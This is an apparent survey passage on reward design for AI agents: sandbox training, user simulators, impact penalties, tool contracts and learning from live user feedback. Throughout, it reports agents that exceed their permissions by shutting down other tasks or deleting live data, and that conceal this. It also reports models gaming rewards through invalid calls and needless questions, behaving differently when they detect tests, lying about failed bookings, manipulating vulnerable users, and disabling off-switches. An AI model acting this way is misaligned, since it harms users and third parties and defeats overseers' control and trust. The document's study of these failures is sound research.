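The last figure is 0.95 − 0.02 × 50. The check is right about every attempt, but training still favours the risky way because a wiped database and a form with the wrong date both score 0. The reset limits how bad an attempt can be. The risky way is better only if the loss from a wipe is worth less than 2.5 completed tasks, which is very little for a database.

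The developer could penalize wiping the database with a reward of −50, but the group-relative formula divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the penalty. If seven attempts earn 1 and the eighth wipes the database, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as for an ordinary failure. In groups of eight where, on average, half the attempts take the risky way and half the careful way, the risky way still has the higher average advantage, about +0.05 against −0.05. Methods that subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation keep the full size of the penalty.

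### Simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated customers using tau-bench's scripts. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customer, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the database check stayed the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some.

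The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. GPT-4o wrote a short message in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and it used polite wording about three times as often. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while people gave them bit by bit. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators were more likely to suggest another approach.

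Part of the gap may come from the check rather than the agent. Among conversations that failed the database check, the people playing the customer rated 70.6% as successful. A person who forgets a detail of the script can end up with a good booking that doesn't match the expected one. The same people rated 33% of the passing conversations as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The participants were also acting and had no real flights to lose, so the study adds realistic conversation to the sandbox but no real stakes. Angry customers with their own money at risk might be even harder for an agent to handle.

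The choice of simulator affects what training achieves. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small chat assistant against different simulated users, keeping the judges and scoring rules the same. One simulated user was a general-purpose model told to act like a person. Another was the same model, further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Afterwards, 283 people compared the trained assistants.

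The assistant trained against the role-playing model earned increasing rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained against the more realistic simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model did not help. In automated tests on real users' requests, the two trained assistants differed most on creative writing and editing. They did not differ measurably on mathematics or coding, where a correct answer matters more than how the assistant handles the person.

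That is good evidence that realism can matter, though it comes from small models that only converse. Training on real messages also doesn't guarantee a realistic simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed, and it scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to real customers. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and people compared with other people scored about 93. UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attributed its results to its poor ability to follow a complicated script.

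### Other people's work on the same computer

A fresh sandbox often runs only the agent's task. If a file is locked or the disk is full, the cause is probably something the agent left behind, and it is sensible to clear it away. On a shared computer, doing the same can destroy someone else's work.

In *CLASHBENCH*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built 268 cases in which another task is already under way when the agent arrives. The agent's task needs something that the other task is using, such as memory, a locked file or a meeting room. For each case, they confirmed that the agent's task worked when the resource was free, ran into trouble while the other task held it, and worked again afterwards. One program checks whether the agent finished its task, and a second checks whether the other task is still healthy. The agent has the technical permissions to stop the other task, but nobody has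 told it who owns that task or given it approval to stop it.

Across 17 models and three coding tools, the agent finished its own task and another task failed in 44.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job, but the graphics processor was busy serving another model. It shut that model down, started the job and reported only that training was running. In another run, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get a room for a client.

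Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the runs where they showed no sign of noticing it. When they mentioned the conflict, they usually went ahead without waiting for an answer, and only 19.4% of those runs ended with the agent stopping to let the user decide. In 31.9% of the deliberate, successful takeovers that an AI judge audited, the final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

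Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Every case contains a conflict, and the agents ran without the approval prompts that many users keep on. Most combinations of model, tool and case ran only once.

The study did not examine how the models were trained, so it can't show that sandboxes caused this behaviour. Rewarding only the requested task would encourage it, since leaving someone else's program running earns nothing and may cause the task to fail. But models also learn from large amounts of human advice about deleting stale lock files and stopping programs that are in the way, which could produce the same behaviour without any reinforcement learning.

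### Telling a sandbox from the real thing

An agent that can recognise a sandbox may learn habits that apply only there. Federico Cassano leads research on Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor. He says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in real use. When it recognises a fake environment, it tries tricks that raise its reward. Cursor therefore tries to make its training environments as close as possible to a user's computer.

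This is a developer's first-hand account, but Cassano gives no rate and describes no test, so it is hard to say how common the behaviour is. The agent might confine tricks it associates with fake environments to those environments, but it might do the same with careful conduct if developers reward that only in sandboxes. Recognising a real system also doesn't guarantee restraint, as the attacks by Anthropic's reward-seeking model showed.

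The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a test, can be worse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports on the Russian site SecurityLab that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The headline quotes the model's admission, roughly "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups recovered only part of the data. The agent's report was apparently honest, so a judge reading the transcript would have caught the failure, but only after the database was destroyed. In a sandbox containing only test databases, the same action would have been harmless.

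### Deleted files and databases in 2026

The best-documented recent case involves OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, July 2026) describes separate complaints of lost data from three developers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* covers the investor Matt Shumer, who was running Codex in a high-autonomy mode. During a cleanup, a second agent reviewing the work misread the variable HOME, which stores the location of the user's personal folder, and ran a command to delete that folder. Shumer stopped it after it had removed most of the files. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, another developer, Bruno Lemos, wrote that the model had deleted an entire live database.

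Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with neither a sandbox nor automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to redefine HOME as a temporary folder and deleted the real home folder by mistake. This explains the loss of personal files, but it doesn't obviously explain the loss of a live database.

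OpenAI had seen signs of this before the release. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the model's system card (the safety report published with a release) gave a destructive action rate of 0.019% in internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The card also described the model as overeager and inclined to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

If the 0.019% rate applied to each task, a million tasks would include about 190 destructive actions. Training could also miss actions this rare, because with eight attempts at each task, only about one group of eight in 660 would contain one. And if the risky method in the earlier example wiped the database at this rate, it would still be the better choice unless one wipe outweighed the value of about 260 completed tasks.

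Nobody has shown that sandbox training caused these deletions. Sottiaux called the error an honest mistake, and an agent that had learned to avoid data loss could still misread a variable. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another loss involving confusion about where a path leads. It attributes that loss to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. Sandbox training plausibly affects whether an agent checks the path before deleting, because in a container that disappears a few minutes later, the check uses a turn and rarely increases the reward.

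### Adding what is missing

Developers can simulate some of the people missing from training environments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found changes the user had made during the work. To address this, OpenAI used a simulated user during reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and it rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI also wrote a new test of whether the model preserves such edits.

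This lets a check score something the environment previously lacked, but only in the situation that the developers thought of. The later GPT-5.6 models still took over another task's resources in 34.5–45.9% of ClashBench runs in Codex. This result shows that users' edits are only one of many things an agent can damage. It doesn't show that the remedy failed, because OpenAI may have trained these models differently.

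ClashBench's two checks could serve as a training reward, although Xie and colleagues used them only for testing. The obvious version would give 1 if the agent finishes its task and the other task stays healthy, and 0 otherwise, so the agent would gain nothing from a takeover. But where the two tasks can't run together, an agent that stops and asks would get the same 0 as one that shuts the other task down. Training would need to reward asking separately and include a simulated user who gives a sensible answer.

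*The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes training environments that vary the timing, the network conditions and the user interface. The agent earns a reward only if it makes exactly the permitted changes and none of the forbidden ones. This design addresses both the unnaturally smooth tools and the frame condition, as long as the environment author's list of forbidden changes is good.

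Other work on realism concerns whether the task makes sense. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites for training. The raw sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, including broken links, contradictory data and missing buttons, and agents could complete 48.6% of the tasks. After automatic checking and repair, they could complete 94.8%. Agents trained on the repaired sites also did better on three existing web benchmarks.

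The repaired sites are more reliable but less realistic in one respect. Each action that changes stored data comes with a list of the fields it may alter, and the simulator blocks any other change and penalises the agent for trying. A real website may accept such a change. Purchases and cancellations on the repaired sites still affect no one, so the better scores are evidence that an agent is competent, but not that it would take care when its actions affect people.

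Some caution seems to carry over from other parts of training. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work, takeovers fell to 38.2% of runs, which is still high, and agents asked the user more often. They recognised conflicts about as often as before, so the sentence changed how they responded to them. Agents that had learned nothing about respecting other people's work would be very unlikely to respond this way. The takeover rate was also lower, at 26.9%, in the 20 cases about everyday matters such as calendars and reservations. Human writing contains a lot about cancelling other people's plans, which might explain the difference, but 20 cases are too few to be sure.

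Developers can also make real use more like the sandbox. By default, Codex runs commands in an isolated space with no network access and can edit only the project's folder. Most of the deletions that OpenAI investigated happened without this protection. Xie and colleagues likewise recommend narrower permissions, isolation and snapshots. These measures suit an agent that writes code, but an agent that refunds customers has to act on a live system. Its developers must either make the reward reflect the consequences missing from the sandbox, for instance by penalizing irreversible changes, or base the reward on real use.

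## Adding side effects to the reward

A developer can make the reward account for a known side effect, as OpenAI did when it rewarded its coding model for leaving a simulated user's edits alone. Researchers have also looked for a penalty that covers side effects nobody has listed. Most of the work on such penalties predates language-model agents and uses simple agents in small simulated worlds.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

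total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The developer measures the agent's effects against the baseline state, d measures the distance from that state, and β sets how much the distance counts. An agent crossing a room can save a few seconds by walking into a vase and breaking it, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, but with a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the value of the saved seconds but not the value of the omelette.

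### Choosing the baseline

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. In another world, a similar belt carries sushi to a hungry diner, and the agent only has to walk past the belt.

| Baseline | What it describes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent pays for changes it didn't cause, so it takes the sushi off the belt to stop the diner from eating it |
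| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The vase would have broken by now, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action | If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the penalty falls due, and once it breaks it is broken in the baseline too |

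A made-up example shows why the agent would put the vase back. Suppose it earns 50 points for the rescue and loses 1 point for each step spent away from the baseline. With 15 steps left, it would lose up to 15 points by keeping the vase safe. It can avoid most of that loss by returning the vase to the belt, and it still keeps the 50 points.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive because it penalizes each action only once. To catch delayed effects, the developer can simulate what follows from both states if the agent does nothing, then compare the results. This requires a good simulator and assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is false for an agent driving a car on a winding road. The baseline then includes a crash, so the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that such an agent might even treat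 letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action.

In a sandbox where only the agent changes anything, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. In a live system, the developer would have to estimate what the state would have been without the agent.

### Two measures of distance

A simple measure asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline. Once it has broken one vase it can't, so breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing extra. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

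d = (1 ÷ N) × sum over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(actual, x))

N is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R(a, x) is 1 if the agent can get from a to x and 0 if it can't. A world containing only two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so d is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four states, so d is 0.75.

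Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of that kind, with later reward counting for less, that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing:

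penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, nothing), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The coefficient λ plays the role of β.

The auxiliary goals can be random because breaking a factory machine, for example, interferes with almost every goal that involves the machine. It therefore changes many of the Q values, and it probably also interferes with what the designers truly wanted. The penalty uses the absolute value of each change, so it applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent facing shutdown could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on helps with nearly any goal.

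### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with one tempting side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a pacing person. With a perfect model of the world, the AUP agent got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline did so in three, and an agent without a penalty did so in two. Turner and colleagues attribute most of AUP's advantage over relative reachability to its stepwise baseline and its use of the absolute value, and they expect relative reachability to do as well if it had both. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that both measures worked in their main test worlds when combined with the stepwise baseline.

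In one of the five worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough. But an AUP agent that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, still disabled its off-switch. These methods also become impractical in larger worlds. Exact relative reachability, for example, requires a comparison for every pair of states.

SafeLife is a harder test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns in certain places or removing red patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that this score be used only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

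Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress views of the world into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, with random growth nearby | 111% | 39% |
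| Build patterns in a quiet world | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% |

Nobody had told the agent about green cells, so AUP reduced a side effect that nobody had specified, although the last reduction is small. A simpler penalty for every changed cell protected the green cells better in two of the quiet worlds but reduced task reward more, and when there was random growth nearby, the agent usually earned nothing under this penalty. AUP also needed careful tuning, because the agent stopped moving when λ was too large. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers.

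### Impact penalties for language-model agents

No published study seems to have trained a language-model agent with relative reachability or AUP. Both methods would require estimating what the agent could still achieve from any state of a large computer system.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of AUP but replace the Q values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. They use the penalty to choose between proposed actions, not to train the agent. The system picks the action with the highest value of

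utility − λ × sum over overseers of |score of the action − score of the baseline action|

The baseline action might be to do nothing or to defer to a person. λ rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target. The measured rates came close to the targets in text-based games and in coding tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent.

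The guarantee covers only harm that someone detects after the action. If the agent cancels the wrong booking and nobody notices, the system counts the action as harmless and becomes less cautious.

### Declaring what each tool does

Another approach describes the effects of each tool in advance. A *tool contract* states what must be true before a call and what the call changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues also include frame clauses, which specify what the call must not change. No documentation or code comment supported such clauses for the telecom company's tool for adding mobile data, so the researchers had to supply two themselves.

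*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool in a simulated office as computing, reading, writing or destructive. A destructive tool is one whose effects can't be undone, such as one that sends email. A program can use these labels to check, without a judge, whether the agent got the user's confirmation before each destructive call, avoided repeating writes whose effects accumulate, and read the relevant data before changing it.

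They then trained small models to imitate attempts that followed these rules. For Qwen3-4B, task success rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never used. The habit of confirming carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, because the model had associated it with the names of familiar ones. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

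CAREFUL-Bench, from the same two researchers, applies effect labels to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Comparing states before and after each call had shown which tools change something. Four annotators, two of them language models, then judged which of those changes are destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych counted a tool as destructive if any annotator did, which gave 24 of the 128 tools. An attempt succeeds only if it passes the original check, makes no destructive calls beyond those in the reference solution, and makes no duplicate writes.

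In the basic category, the leading model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell less, from 71.5% to 69.0%, and moved into first place.

The measured size of the problem depends heavily on the labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls according to one annotator's labels and 201 according to the combined labels, partly because the annotators disagreed about whether overwriting a file destroys data. The ranking of models hardly changed between the two sets of labels.

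Writing contracts by hand is slow, so Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had a language model infer them from documentation and from records of the state before and after each call. They used the contracts to decide which tools to offer the agent at each step. On 102 simulated tasks, the agent succeeded 98% of the time with inferred contracts and 99% with handwritten ones. But the inferred contracts can include only variables from a list fixed in advance. If the list doesn't include other passengers' seats, no contract can cover a cancellation's effect on those seats.

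### Asking before irreversible actions

Contracts can also trigger a rule that the agent must ask before acting. Tools rarely enforce such rules themselves. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, and estimates that 90% of the destructive ones run without a confirmation step in their own software. The application running the agent could still ask for confirmation.

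Effect labels alone don't make agents ask for confirmation. When Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the tool descriptions on the leaderboard, none of eight models changed measurably. Asking also lowers a model's score on the leaderboard, because the scripted user never replies and the turn then fails. Models trained to ask for confirmation lost about 1.5 points this way.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average when the user replied, but mostly by asking for missing details rather than permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six while getting confirmation for every such call. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

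A stricter rule blocks the action outright. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to undo each proposed change. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a reversal that costs a fee scores less, and an effect outside the system scores 0. The gate blocks any call that scores below 0.8. They tested it with six models in three areas of tau2-bench, and average reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

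Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 in the airline tasks. In the retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns, although customers are often entitled to return an item.

Even the airline gains are weak evidence for the gate. In a separate test with one model, a version of the gate that blocked almost every change raised the score as much as the full version did. Zhang and colleagues found 23 airline tasks on which doing nothing earns full marks. If the 50 airline tasks that Kang and colleagues ran include all 23, an agent that did nothing would score 0.46. Four of the six models scored between 0.45 and 0.48 with the gate.

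Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user instead of blocking, but withheld its results because their records conflicted. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can allow a plan, block it, ask the user or send it back for revision. The extra options should reduce needless refusals, but the monitor still relies on labels for each step's side effects and irreversibility.

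### Harms outside the represented state

All these methods need a description of the world that includes the harm. In the case of the brother who loses his seat when the agent cancels his sister's trip, a distance measure counts the loss if the state includes who holds which seat. A contract counts it if the contract's author listed other passengers among the things a cancellation affects. Under a rule that requires asking before cancelling, the agent asks the sister, who may agree without telling her brother. None of the methods counts what the trip meant to him, because the airline's database doesn't record that.

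The developer no longer has to list harms in the reward, but still has to decide what the state represents, and the reward doesn't penalize the agent for harms the state leaves out. Kovalenko and Redchych acknowledge this limit. In the leaderboard's simulator, contacting customer support changes nothing and placing a stock order doesn't reduce the account balance, so comparing states can't detect either effect. They relied on human judgement for such cases.

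Deciding what to record is still easier than predicting what could go wrong. In SafeLife, the agent could see the green cells, and one arbitrary auxiliary goal gave them some protection even though nobody had named them. A copy of an airline's database contains many fields that no one would think to mention in a reward. A rough penalty can even protect things that the state doesn't record, if harming them usually requires changing something that it does. For example, penalizing changes to other passengers' bookings would protect the brother's plans without any record of them.

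That protection is weakest when a small or ordinary change can cause serious harm. If the agent emails the customer's brother her medical reason for cancelling, the database's table of sent messages gains one row, just as it does for a routine receipt. A penalty based on the number of changed rows would be the same for both emails, so one large enough to stop the disclosure would also stop the receipts.

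## Rewards measured in real use

Some developers also compute rewards from how people respond to an agent's work on real files, such as whether they keep, change or throw away the result. Real use involves many of the people and consequences that sandboxes leave out, but the developer still has to turn users' reactions into a number, and many effects never produce a reaction.

### Cursor's live training

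Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, which can run on the company's own model, Composer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a second stage that uses the work of real users. Their reason is that a developer can imitate a user's computer fairly well but not the user.

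One cycle takes about five hours:

1. People work with the current version, and software in the editor turns their interactions into signals.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the signals into rewards.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, to catch serious regressions.
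5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and the cycle starts again.

Because the cycle is short, each version learns almost entirely from its own behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say that data from older versions would make training harder and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches.

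Cursor doesn't publish the reward formula. It says that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes and that users' responses supply reward signals, but it doesn't list which responses count. The measures in its A/B test of versions on live users suggest what Cursor is aiming for. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

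These gains are modest and hard to interpret without the starting rates, the number of users or a margin of error. For example, if 10% of responses had drawn a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%. Faster replies alone may also have pleased users.

Still, an edit's survival is better evidence of its quality than a judge's score for the transcript. To compare versions of the software around the model, Cursor also tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. Neither measure distinguishes code that stays because it is good from code that stays because nobody has looked at it closely. Cursor reports that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since early January 2026 and that the median code submission has more than doubled in size, so developers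 probably have less time to examine each edit.

### Two ways around the reward

Composer found at least two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first was to deliberately make an invalid tool call, such as one the editor could not carry out, when it was likely to fail the task. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so these failures never counted against Composer.

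Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then averages −0.4, while an attempt discarded for a broken call counts as 0. Discarded attempts produce no updates, so training never rewarded broken calls directly. But each update that made failed valid attempts less likely shifted probability to other outputs, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

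The other exploit was harder to recognise. Because part of the reward came from edits, Composer got no penalty for code it didn't write, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward asking never became a bad choice, however often the model did it. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of responses with edits, which would otherwise have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues don't say what the change was.

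Most rewards give an agent too little credit for asking before it cancels a stranger's seat, whereas Composer's reward gave too much credit for asking. So a developer can't simply add a bonus for questions. The reward has to depend on whether the answer was worth the interruption, and the user is a better source for that than the log.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch, because real users complain while a simulated test only records a higher score. The argument has some merit, but their own example supports it only weakly, since monitoring of edit rates, rather than user complaints, exposed the needless questions. They also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but it assumes such a reward, which is difficult to build.

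### Learning from what users say next

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, makes a broader case for having users judge open-ended work. It argues that every test or rubric only approximates what the user wanted. The team chose to train directly on users' reactions instead of training a reward model on them, because a reward model would be a fixed summary of what users want, which a stronger agent could exploit.

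The data came from senior engineers inside the company who used a coding assistant for their daily work. It contains 125,528 attempts, divided into 535,737 rounds, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's full response. Qwen-Plus, a language model, labeled each user's reply by what it implied about the quality of the previous response. "No, revert it" counts as negative, and so does a repeat of the same request in other words. The model had to cite the words that supported each label and choose "neutral" when the reply was unclear.

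Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the signals were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers whose request had gone well usually just moved on to the next one.

The training method, Span-KTO, treats the response to each request as one span. For every span it computes

r = sum over the span's tokens of [log P_new(token) − log P_old(token)]

where P_old is the probability under the model before this training and P_new the probability under the model now. Training pushes r above a running average for spans that users approved of and below it for spans they rejected. It treats neutral spans as ordinary examples to imitate.

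| Benchmark | Plain imitation of the same data | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (internal software tasks) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following the coding tool's instructions) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

Span-KTO also did best on the other two benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. So users' replies contain useful information about how to do the work. But most of this evidence comes from benchmarks that check code, so we can learn little from it about side effects. The closest evidence is a separate comparison in which an AI judge scored attempts on six kinds of fault, including "overaction". Among solved SWE-bench Verified tasks, scores improved on all six, but by only 0.5% to 6.8%.

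A user's complaint is also imprecise, because it covers a whole response in which most steps may have been fine. A simpler method only changes how much weight each span gets in imitation training. With this method, discarding the rejected spans lowered the average score on the three SWE-bench tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%.

The neutral spans are the larger problem for side effects. The team removed long tool outputs and the assistant's reasoning from the transcripts before they were judged, so the label depends mainly on what the user wrote. If the assistant deletes a colleague's file and the engineer, unaware, asks for the next feature, the round will probably count as neutral or even as approval. The model then learns to imitate the response, including the deletion.

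### When users reward the wrong thing

Strong reactions from users can also give the wrong signal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. Its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of good advice, and they validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

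OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI doesn't present them as the only cause.

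The A/B test did not reveal the problem because the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A test that measures approval can't detect when a model has become too good at getting it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

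Williams, Carroll and colleagues had seen worse results a year earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool calls and tended to give a bad rating when told about the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

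Williams and colleagues then tried using another language model to choose harmful conversations to remove from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant began discouraging the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Composer's needless questions were similar, since both models avoided a step that might earn a bad score. Composer's behavior was far milder, but Composer learned it from real users in 2026.

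In another setting, simulated users asked a chatbot for something like therapy, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encouraged harmful habits only in them. To see why such a small minority is enough, suppose every user gives 1 to a response they like and −1 to one they dislike.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
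|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 1.00 |

The last two averages differ by only 0.04, which a company could easily overlook. But training adjusts the model's response to each kind of conversation, and in conversations with susceptible users the difference is 2 points. The model only needs some clue about which users are susceptible. The experiment's user descriptions made them fairly easy to identify, although the result held even when the descriptions did not say outright that someone was gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change in the model's behavior.

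The users were simulated and had exaggerated weaknesses, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a real product would do this. It does show that the average rating can be high even when a few people are seriously harmed.

### The debate on grounded rewards

One response is to measure what happened to people instead of asking whether they liked the answer. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, with "human prejudgement", in which a rater scores an action without seeing its consequences. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

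The main argument for rewards measured in real use is about capability. If the reward is a rater's opinion, an agent can't learn a strategy that is better than the rater realises. The same argument applies to harm, because a rater can't penalise damage that shows up only in the consequences of the agent's actions.

Silver and Sutton recognise that no single measurement would serve every user's goal, so they sketch a two-level system. A neural network combines measured signals into a reward suited to the user's request, and the agent learns to raise that reward. For "improve my fitness", the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps. Users' feedback then adjusts the network, and this is supposed to correct a badly chosen combination.

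Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that someone still has to choose the signals, and that each can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback doesn't solve this, because a capable enough agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes argues that a clever method for choosing among signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

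He also considers rewarding only short-term results. That would give the agent less reason to seek power over its users, but it would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Byrnes is writing about future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are less worrying because much of their behaviour comes from human writing. He also accepts that the usual remedy, watching what the agent does and then correcting the reward, works well for now. Cursor's two repairs are examples of this. Byrnes expects the remedy to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

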